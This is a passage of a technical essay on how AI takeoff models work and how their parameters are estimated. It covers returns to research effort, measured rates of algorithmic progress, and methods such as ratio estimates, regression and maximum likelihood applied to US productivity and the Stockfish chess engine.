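# Estimating the parameters of AI takeoff models from data and expert judgement

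## What takeoff models calculate and which numbers they need

A takeoff model is a set of equations for predicting how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would improve as AI systems take over AI research. "Takeoff" means the period of unusually fast progress that might follow, because better AI systems would be better at AI research and so would build still better systems. Modellers use the equations to work out whether progress would speed up, hold steady or slow down. They also use them to roughly estimate timing, such as how many months might separate AI that can do some research tasks from AI that can do all of them.

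The models' answers depend on a few numbers that nobody knows well. The most obvious reason is that no company has replaced all its researchers with AI systems, so there is no data on how fast progress would be afterwards. Forecasters have to rely on data from the years in which humans did the research, and that record is short. It also comes from a period when computing power and algorithms improved together, which, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, makes it hard to say how much of the progress each produced.

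Companies hold much of the other evidence. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed the quantities a modeller would want. They found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems to do research, and only uncertain estimates of the computation used to train models since 2024. The figures companies do publish can be hard to use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, an outsider can't tell whether it rose from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

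*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that modeling is useful because forecasters weigh the same considerations even without a model, and a model makes them do so openly and lets other people change the numbers. It comes from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress.

### The law of motion

Most of these models share one equation, or a close relative of it. It descends from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of how research turns into better technology:

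dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of AI performance. If a new training method matches last year's performance with half the computation, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a benchmark. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match it by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold on that measure. The growth of A is called algorithmic progress, and dA/dt is its rate at a given moment. E is research effort, the number of human and AI researchers adjusted for their skill and speed.

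The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more research effort is applied at once. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress per month. If λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by only about 1.4, because some of them repeat each other's work and some problems can't be split into parts that people can work on at the same time.

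β (beta) describes how quickly further improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises. Its role is easiest to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the proportional growth rate, E^λ · A^(−β). If effort stays constant and β = 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. Other fields have gone through something similar: Chan and colleagues mention computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where a steady rate of progress took more and more researchers.

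The main point of dispute in the literature is the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If effort has doubled every twelve months for years, and efficiency every eight, then each doubling of effort has produced 1.5 doublings of efficiency, so r is 1.5. This works because efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if rising effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems. Cunningham and colleagues show that under this condition r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

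### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

While humans do the research, E is set outside the equation and rises when companies hire more people. After full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can replace every human researcher at an AI company, E depends on A. Modelers usually assume that the two are proportional, E = kA, where k is a constant.

Chan and colleagues give two grounds for assuming that the amount of AI research labour is proportional to A. If A measures how efficiently a finished AI system runs, doubling A lets a company run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. If A measures how efficiently a company can train a system, doubling A yields a more capable system but no extra copies. The modeller then has to assume that capability converts into researchers in strict proportion, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. This second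 assumption matters because the existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency.

Putting E = kA into the law of motion gives a growth rate of

(1/A) · dA/dt = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β (r > 1), the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller than β (r < 1), better AI still makes the researchers stronger, but the problems get harder even faster, so growth slows. If λ equals β (r = 1), efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate.

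With the invented values λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 87% as long as the one before it (2 to the power −0.2), so if the first takes 6 months, the next two take 5.2 and 4.5 months. If β is 0.8 instead, r falls to 0.75 and the doublings slow down, taking 6, 6.9 and 7.9 months.

r settles the direction of the change, though it doesn't settle the pace. Values of λ = 1.2 and β = 0.8 also give r = 1.5, but the gap between λ and β is twice as wide as in the original case, and the doublings take 6 months, 4.5 and 3.4. So a forecaster who reports r alone has left out something the calculation needs. Chan and colleagues, averaging published estimates for three subfields of AI research, work with a gap of 0.39, close to the faster of these two examples.

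If each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, the doubling times never add up to more than about 46 months, so the formula alone gives infinite efficiency in under four years, which is physically impossible. As Chan and colleagues note, r must eventually fall below 1, so a modeller also needs an estimate of how much further software can improve.

Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. In their version, progress accelerates on its own if three quantities multiply to more than 1: the returns to research (r), the elasticity of research effort to AI capability, and the elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency. Assuming E = kA means assuming that the two elasticities multiply to exactly 1, which reduces the condition to r > 1. There is no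 particular reason to expect the elasticities to multiply to 1 before full automation, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on how much research effort rises with capability.

### The main models

Several of the models track effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains with four times the computation and algorithms three times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold. This lets a modeller put hardware and software progress on one scale and ask how much effective compute an AI system needs to do a given share of human work.

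Most later researchers build on or dispute Tom Davidson's early compute-centric model (2023). The model splits hardware and software research into many tasks. AI takes over more of these tasks as effective compute rises, and the extra research feeds back into the law of motion.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, put a similar mechanism inside a model of the whole economy in *GATE* (2025). Investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out the supply and quality of data, and that it treats all algorithmic progress as a single dimension, when some improvements may help large training runs more than small ones.

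In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) study a narrower case, in which AI systems improve their own software without additional computing hardware.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* of December 2025 has three stages. AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them), and then improves itself without human researchers. The model dates the coding stage by extrapolating measurements from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. Davidson and Houlden look mainly at trends in efficiency, while the AI Futures group thinks the quality of research taste is a better indicator of whether progress would accelerate. The group's model still includes the familiar balance between ideas getting harder to find and AI systems getting better at finding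 them.

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) built a series of increasingly complex models, drawn as diagrams of feedback loops that show the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Their rough calibration suggests that the loops are currently too weak to meet this condition but are getting stronger.

### The numbers that go in

The law of motion covers only the simplest case, and each thing it leaves out brings in another parameter.

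E, for example, combines several quantities. Researchers need computation to run experiments, so if the number of artificial researchers grows rapidly while the stock of chips stays the same, the outcome depends heavily on whether each researcher can work with fewer experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily research labour and computation can replace each other.

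Research effort also jumps at full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single company could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs today. Under the law of motion, a thousandfold rise in E multiplies the speed of progress by 1,000^λ, which is about 8 if λ is 0.3 and about 63 if λ is 0.6. A shortage of computation could lower either figure.

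Modeling the period before full automation requires a separate parameter, the gap in effective compute between AI that can do, say, 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them.

| Parameter | Meaning | Status | What estimates rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of algorithmic progress | How many times A grows in a year | Mostly measured | Records of past models; estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues run from 1.5 to 10 times a year |
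| Returns to research effort (r) | Doublings of A per doubling of cumulative research effort | Partly measured | Short histories of efficiency, with stand-ins for effort such as counts of paper authors |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | How easily research labour replaces computation for experiments, and the reverse | Partly measured | An attempt using changes in relative prices, with inconclusive results |
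| Speed-up from full automation | How many times faster algorithmic progress becomes when AI replaces all human researchers | Mostly guessed | Judgement, helped by surveys of how much today's tools speed people up |
| Distance to the limits of software | How far A can still rise before no improvement is left | Mostly guessed | Interviews and speculation about physical and biological comparisons |
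| Capability gap between partial and full automation | How much more effective compute AI needs to do all tasks than to do some of them | Mostly guessed | Analogy and judgement; nobody has yet observed the far end |

The label "mostly measured" somewhat overstates how well the value in the top row is known. Estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5 times a year, which means doubling about every 20 months, to 10 times a year, which means doubling in less than four months. Part of the spread comes from people measuring different things, such as one stage of training or the entire process, but a modeller still has to choose which estimate to use.

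The survey evidence on speed-ups is also weaker than it looks, because it records people's impressions of tools that help them, and we can infer little from it about a company that has no human researchers left. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated theirs at about 4 times, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. The AI Futures group states that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

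### Putting probabilities on unknown numbers

Nobody can defend a single value for most of these parameters, so modellers use probability distributions, which divide 100% of belief among the values a parameter might have. The median has half the probability below it and half above. Other quantiles mark different shares: the 10th percentile has 10% of the probability below it, and the 90th percentile has 90%.

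One developer of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gave an overall forecast for the full automation of coding with a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032, and a 90th percentile of 2085. He thought automation might come five years before his median date or fifty years after it, which the median alone would not have shown.

A prior is the distribution for a quantity before someone takes a body of data into account, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. For example, a forecaster might think that r is either 0.8 or 1.6, with 50% on each. She then sees data that would be three times as probable if r were 1.6 as if it were 0.8. She multiplies the 1.6 half of her prior by three and rescales so that the total is 100%, which gives a posterior of 75% on 1.6 and 25% on 0.8. If the data had been almost equally probable under both values, her posterior would have stayed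 close to 50–50. The guessed parameters in the table are like this second case, so their posteriors depend almost entirely on the priors.

People often summarise a posterior with a credible interval, a range that contains the quantity with a stated probability, given the data, the prior and the model. Chan and colleagues give 90% credible intervals for r in three subfields of AI research, and two of the three intervals include values both above and below 1.

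### Noise, ignorance and wrong equations

A wide distribution can have quite different causes, and they call for different remedies.

Some of the uncertainty comes from noisy data. Counts of paper authors track research effort only loosely, and outside estimates of a company's training computation may be too high for one model and too low for the next. More observations help because these errors partly cancel out, but they don't remove errors that all point the same way. For example, if rising computation inflated every past estimate of algorithmic progress, another five years of the same kind of data would not correct the inflation.

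Other quantities have one fixed value that nobody knows. One example is the distance to the limits of software. There is presumably a fact about how efficient AI algorithms can get, but no dataset samples it. Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, then had others review the guesses. One of the two researchers later agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty about this parameter was much larger than the range in their Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with parameter values drawn at random from their distributions. More runs would not have helped, because the input range was too narrow.

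Structural uncertainty, or doubt about the equations themselves, is harder to quantify. E might not rise in proportion to A, or r might change as computation becomes scarce, and a distribution for r will not reveal that the formula is wrong. When the AI Futures group rebuilt its earlier model, its median date for the full automation of coding moved about three to five years later, and the group attributes more of its change of view to the new equations than to new evidence. The forecaster with the 2085 tail then set his own median at mid-2032, a year and a half later than the rebuilt model's late 2030, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not found and for data shortages that the model leaves out.

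## Measuring how fast AI algorithms improve

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They can see that this year's models are more capable than last year's and estimate how much more computation went into training them, and they credit algorithms with whatever improvement the extra computation doesn't explain. As Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) note in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, economists often measure productivity in the same way, by subtracting the growth of capital and labour from output growth.

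This kind of remainder includes the effects of everything the researcher left out or measured badly. Better training data counts as algorithmic progress in nearly all the estimates below, and so does any computation a company used but didn't disclose.

### Subtracting computation from capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the subtraction in one line:

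growth of A = (growth of capability ÷ γ) − growth of training computation

The growth rates are logarithmic, so subtracting one from another is the same as dividing the corresponding multiples. Capability here means METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. γ (gamma) is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training computation, with algorithms held fixed.

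Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, which means it grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is 0.454, so doubling the computation lengthens the horizon by 37%. A company that never changed its algorithms would therefore have had to multiply its computation by about 14 every year to stay on the trend. If a company stayed on the trend while multiplying its computation by only 4 every year, the estimated yearly growth factor of A is 14/4, or 3.5.

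If the figure for computation is too low, the estimate for A is too high by the same factor, and vice versa. For example, if computation actually grew fivefold a year, the remainder falls to 2.8, and if it grew threefold, the remainder rises to 4.7.

An analyst who puts every model's training computation at half its true value still gets the growth rate right. Errors that change over time distort the growth rate, and they are likely because outside estimates have become less certain since 2024. If the estimate for an older model is right and the estimate for a model two years newer is half the true value, computation appears to grow by a factor of 4 a year when it actually grew by a factor of 5.7. The analyst then reports that algorithms improved by a factor of 3.5 a year instead of 2.5. The same mistake over a six-year record would inflate the yearly figure by only 12%.

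Errors in γ can change the estimate more. If its true value is a fifth lower, a company with fixed algorithms would have needed 26 times the computation each year instead of 14, and the remainder would be 6.5, nearly double the original estimate.

### The 2024 estimate of about three times a year

Most later work responds to an estimate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) published in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers, and added some evaluations of their own. The tests measured how well each model predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The largest model used more than 100 million times as much computation as the smallest.

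To separate algorithms from computation, they started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on. They then let both inputs become more useful every year. In simplified notation, their preferred version is

L = a / (N·e^(nt))^p + b / (D·e^(dt))^q

L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), D is the amount of training text, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The rates n and d measure how quickly better algorithms let models do more with a given number of parameters and a given amount of text. For example, if n is 0.5, a model built one year after the reference date performs as though it had 1.65 times its actual number of parameters. The fitted values of a, b, p, q, n and d are those that best match the data.

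Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d when N and D stay fixed. Ho and colleagues found that this growth doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3.

They also tried about 90 versions of the equation. Pooling the ten that best predicted held-out data barely changed the median, to 7.8 months, but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, equivalent to a yearly improvement of between 1.6 and 256 times. The central estimate is therefore fairly stable across equations, but the upper limit depends heavily on which equations the analyst includes.

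The paper's best-known number, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, comes from applying the doubling time across those nine years. Ho and colleagues found no gain of even half that size anywhere in their data. In those data, computation and algorithms had also improved together.

Another problem is that the equation assumes all labs have equally good algorithms at any given date. If algorithm quality differs between labs that train larger and smaller models, the fit can attribute the effect of model size to algorithms, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill, who worked on the time-horizon estimate, argued that true progress could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 figure. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 paper, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026).

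### Why later estimates are higher

The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Whitfill and colleagues include both stages because METR tests finished models. Their full calculation gives an improvement of 3.5 times a year, as in the rounded example above, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37.

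The agreement between 2.7 and 3.5 is weaker support than it looks. Post-training should have raised the newer figure, and its interval is so wide that it is compatible with almost every other estimate. The γ used for the newer estimate also comes from only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Whitfill and colleagues had to adjust the computation figures because Llama's developers trained small and large models on the same text instead of giving the larger ones more.

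Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a broad capability score. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on one scale, which is also the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then fitted

capability score = slope × log(training computation) + algorithmic quality

The slope corresponds to γ. They estimated it by comparing small and large models within a family, which share a training recipe and differ only in computation. They had enough data for three families, with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168, and algorithmic quality at the capability frontier rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, the yearly increase in the natural logarithm of A, so A grows by a factor of about 6 each year.

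Estimates vary widely between model families. The slope from LLaMA 2 implies improvement by a factor of 4 a year, and the slope from Llama 3.1 implies a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues (2025) distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it, so the headline figure of 6 is an average of estimates whose differences nobody has explained.

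The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. The paper estimates how fast later developers can match a level of ability that someone else has already reached. It picks a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined benchmark, and finds the models that reached it with less training computation than any model before them. A line through those models shows how quickly the computation needed to reach that score fell. Among models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement of each score level gave 60-fold.

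In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author prefers the median because outliers affect it less and some of the steep results are due to a single model, Grok 3. The choice of target score also matters. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains, using older work on image recognition, that early models can reach an easy target with a little more computation, which makes algorithms seem to matter less, but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one.

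Catch-up progress should be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can learn from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training computation. The follower's total excludes the computation used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate for this reason. A company at the frontier has no stronger outside model to copy, so the MIRI figure is a poor choice for a takeoff model of that company.

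| Estimate | Growth of A per year | Stated range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 | Pre-training only, judged by text prediction, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 1.9 to 37 | Pre-training and post-training, judged by METR's time horizon |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 1 to 50 | Models at the capability frontier, judged by a combined benchmark score |
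| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess, 2026) | 10 times | 2 to 50 | All training computation, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 (a forecast for the following year, centred on 20) | Catching up with abilities that earlier models already had |

Ho's figure of 10 is a judgement that he says might change from one day to the next. He reached it after reviewing published estimates whose error bars ran from 1.1 to 300 times a year. He also notes that developers can train models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally useful elsewhere, which would inflate any estimate that relies on benchmark scores.

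### What the remainder contains

Ho's own guess of 10 times a year would mean that algorithms became about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024. This is puzzling because the two models don't look different enough in design to account for such a large gain.

Better data could explain part of the gap. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages but now spend billions of dollars selecting, writing and generating material for the skills they want. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held data and model size fixed and estimated algorithmic progress at only about 1.6 times a year. For comparison, the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 that Cunningham and colleagues use as a benchmark averages about 2.5 times a year.

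There is also evidence that better data can't explain all of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency. Newer datasets may do better, and such comparisons provide little evidence about the specialised data that companies now buy for post-training.

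### Gains that depend on training scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, swapped its modern components one at a time for older ones, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so estimates made that way are too high. Even after adding published figures for improvements they hadn't tested, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

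They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the size of 2017 training runs gives an advantage of about a factor of 77. In 2024, Ho and colleagues had summarised the same change of design as a single factor of 7.2.

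The other gain that grew with scale came from changing how developers divide computation between model size and the amount of training text. Until 2022, many followed a rule that made large models too large for their training data. The better rule makes little difference to small models but reduces the computation needed for large ones severalfold. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year, for models near the frontier. The new rule and the Transformer together account for 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms.

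Algorithms may not have a single rate of improvement if the gains depend on scale. Suppose the advantage of a new design over an old one rises with training computation to the power 0.35. If computation grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, as it has for notable models, the advantage grows by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or about 1.6, a year. Measured against the old design, algorithms then seem to improve by more than 60% a year, even if nobody has invented anything since the new design appeared.

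Gundlach and colleagues give an example with almost the same numbers. They imagine a series of increasingly large models that all use a mixture of experts, a modern design in which only part of the model processes each word. Measured efficiency rises by 63% a year if the models are compared with an LSTM. The design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer of the same scale, so with that reference the growth rate is zero. Both results are correct, and they differ only because they use different reference models.

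Historical rates of algorithmic improvement come from years when training computation grew rapidly, but takeoff modellers often apply them to a company whose stock of chips stays the same. If most past gains came from using a few designs at increasing scale, the rate would drop once scale stopped rising, unless automated researchers found other kinds of improvement.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 arithmetic operations, and the figures for 2023 require extending the curves to about 10^22. Over that distance, small changes in the fitted slopes make a large difference to the estimates, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Earlier statistical work can't settle the question. Ho and colleagues found that equations in which the scaling behaviour changed over time fitted the data about as well as the equation they chose, and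 in 2025 they had too few models to test for scale dependence in detail. Ho also notes that capabilities improved during the year before his February 2026 essay even though training computation grew little. Better data explains that more easily than a few designs whose benefits appear only at larger scale.

### Training efficiency or running efficiency

Takeoff modellers haven't settled whether A should measure training efficiency or running efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use training efficiency and treat the computation used to run models as a separate input, while Chan and colleagues count both kinds of efficiency gain as software advances.

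Training efficiency and running efficiency can move in opposite directions. Gundlach and colleagues, citing an Epoch AI estimate, equate the gain from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to using 10 times the pre-training computation. On a training measure, A rose tenfold, but these models also need much more computation to run, so a company using them as researchers could run fewer at once on the same chips. The reverse happens when a developer trains a small model for longer than usual, which takes extra computation in training but produces a model that needs little to run.

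All the estimates in the table concern training. Prices offer some indirect evidence about running costs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate based on the falling price of using open models, which anyone can download and host. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the estimate is that better algorithms cut running costs by a factor of about 3 each year. Prices also reflect profit margins and competition, and restricting the estimate to open models removes only some of that influence.

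How fast an automated workforce could grow depends on running efficiency, which needs its own estimate even though its rate of improvement resembles the 2024 estimate for training. Chan and colleagues write that, after full automation, the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the workforce 100-fold "over months or years". If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, that takes a little over four years. At 10-fold a year it takes two years, and at MIRI's 60-fold a year it takes less than 14 months. The shorter times assume that running efficiency improves as fast as the highest training estimates, and the price data don't support that.

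## Estimating the returns to research from historical data

To estimate r, a modeller has to compare growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort over the same years. Effort is harder to measure because nobody records it directly, so researchers use stand-ins such as the number of papers, authors, employees or test runs. Switching from one stand-in to another can change the estimate of r by a factor of two.

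The statistical method matters too. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared four methods and tried them on the US economy, a chess program and several other kinds of software. All four start from the growth-rate form of the law of motion, with a constant θ (theta) added for the overall pace:

g = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

where g is the proportional growth rate of efficiency.

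### Dividing one growth rate by the other

The simplest method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. To see when this gives r, take logarithms of both sides:

ln g = ln θ + λ · ln E − β · ln A

The logarithm of a quantity changes at that quantity's proportional growth rate. So ln E rises at the growth rate of effort, g_E, and ln A rises at g. θ doesn't change, which leaves

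growth rate of g = λ · g_E − β · g

If progress is steady, g is constant and the left side is zero. Then λ · g_E = β · g, so r = λ/β = g/g_E, the ratio of the two growth rates.

If progress isn't steady, the same equation rearranges to

g / g_E = r − (growth rate of g) / (β · g_E)

The ratio is then too high when progress is slowing down and too low when it is speeding up. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so that r is 1. If effort grows at 40% a year and g falls by 10% a year, the ratio is 1 + 0.1/(0.5 × 0.4), or 1.5. An analyst would conclude that fully automated research would accelerate, although the true value of r is exactly at the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

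The error gets smaller as β gets larger. Erdil and colleagues also show that if effort rises continuously and λ is large, the ratio of average growth rates is close to r even when progress hasn't been steady. When λ is small, the ratio can be far from r. The method needs just two numbers, but they recommend it only for rough calculations.

### Why two rising trends can't separate λ and β

The logarithmic equation is also something an analyst can fit to data. She splits the record into short periods, measures how fast A grew in each, and runs a linear regression:

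ln(growth rate of A in a period) = ln θ + λ · ln(average effort) − β · ln(A at the start) + error

This regression gives λ and β directly and doesn't assume steady progress. But it takes the logarithm of the change in efficiency over each period, which is only defined if efficiency rises. Longer periods make a rise more likely, but research effort then changes so much within each period that its average describes it poorly. Erdil and colleagues didn't use regression on US productivity because it fell between 1976 and 1983.

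A more serious problem arises when efficiency and effort have both grown at steady rates, because the data then determine only the ratio of λ to β. Suppose the growth rates give an r of 1.5. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, each year's extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and efficiency's growth rate stays constant. The same happens with λ = 1.2 and β = 0.8, and both pairs fit the record perfectly once θ is adjusted. The record therefore cannot show whether extra effort helped a lot while the problems got harder quickly, or helped a little while they got harder slowly. To find out, an analyst would need a stretch of years in which effort jumped or stalled and efficiency did not move in step with it.

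This ambiguity matters because a takeoff model needs the gap between λ and β as well as their ratio. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. Under the law of motion, the time to a given speed-up is inversely proportional to the gap. Chan and colleagues use a gap of 0.39. With the smaller pair of values, the gap is 0.1 and the tenfold rise would take about six years.

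In real data, ln A and ln E can be almost perfectly correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the effective sample size for estimating λ and β separately is about 1 − ρ² times the actual one. For US productivity and the number of US researchers between 1948 and 2014, ρ is 0.974, so 67 years of data provide about as much information as three independent observations. The correlation doesn't reduce the precision of an estimate of the ratio r = λ/β in the same way, which is why people report r with more confidence than either exponent.

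### Adding chance to the equation

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. This requires an equation that assigns probabilities to outcomes, but the law of motion is deterministic. Erdil and colleagues therefore replace it with a random process that drifts upwards, fluctuates and, for some data sets, occasionally jumps. More research effort makes the process run faster, so a month of intense work counts as several ordinary months of both progress and random variation.

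They then calculate the probability of the change between each pair of successive observations, given values of λ, β and θ. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record, and a computer searches for the parameter values that maximize it.

This works best when the data are plentiful and the description of luck is roughly right. Erdil and colleagues found that the estimates of λ, β and r change substantially depending on whether people working at the same time are assumed to share good and bad luck or each have their own. If the description of luck is wrong, more data may not correct the estimates.

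They first applied the method to figures on the US economy that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2020. In this data, efficiency is total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Research effort is spending on intellectual property divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so the ratio of the two growth rates is 0.27. Maximum likelihood estimation gives about 0.25.

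The two exponents are much less certain, as the correlation suggests. λ is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β is 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. Erdil and colleagues refitted the model 100 times to resampled data, and λ was negative in six of the fits, which would mean that extra research slows progress.

Another test compared the model that includes research effort with one in which effort has no effect (λ = 0). The model with effort fits better, but if effort really had no effect, chance alone would produce an improvement at least that large about 13% of the time. So the data provide only weak evidence that measured research input affects US productivity. Research may well matter a great deal and still fail this test, because a steady trend would fit the data nearly as well as a count of researchers. But the case that more researchers raised productivity has to rest on other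 evidence. The estimate of 0.25 assumes that they did, so it is a poor reason to expect a low r in AI.

### The chess engine

Erdil and colleagues got their most reliable estimate from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each new version improves its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Doubling the computing time adds about 99 Elo points, so each improvement can be converted into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. These conversions give 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2023. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

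The number of tests rose and fell while efficiency kept improving, so the two series are much less correlated than in the US data and the exponents can be estimated separately. The estimates are 0.392 for λ (standard error 0.079), 0.476 for β (0.066) and 0.825 for r (0.15). The estimate of r is below 1, but 1 is little more than one standard error away.

The simple ratio would have given a very different answer of about 2.4 (0.55/0.23), since efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. With the fitted exponents, λ · g_E − β · g is 0.392 × 0.23 − 0.476 × 0.55, or about −0.17. This implies that the growth rate was falling by roughly 17% a year, and the ratio comes out too high when growth is slowing. Luck may also explain some of the difference. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network for judging positions. That jump raises average growth, but a model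 that allows for jumps can treat it as a rare event.

Including research effort improves the model's fit significantly here, which it did not do in the US data. If the number of tests had no effect, an improvement this large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the observations and used it to predict the rest. The version with research effort made the later data about 16 times more probable than the version without it, which is a modest advantage for a sample of this size.

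Progress could still affect effort, because developers may run more tests when the program seems ripe for improvement. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes effort and affects progress only through effort. Erdil and colleagues couldn't find anything suitable, and they say the resulting bias could go in either direction.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts more weight on Stockfish than on the other software fields because Stockfish has the best data. That makes sense as a judgement about data quality, but chess data can't show how closely improving a chess program resembles improving a language model.

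### Estimating r from a single growth rate

The law of motion has three unknowns (λ, β and θ), so an analyst needs growth rates from at least three periods, or at least four to also estimate the size of the random fluctuations. Most software fields have only one published growth rate, covering a decade or two. Maximum likelihood cannot determine the three values from that one rate, because countless combinations fit it equally well.

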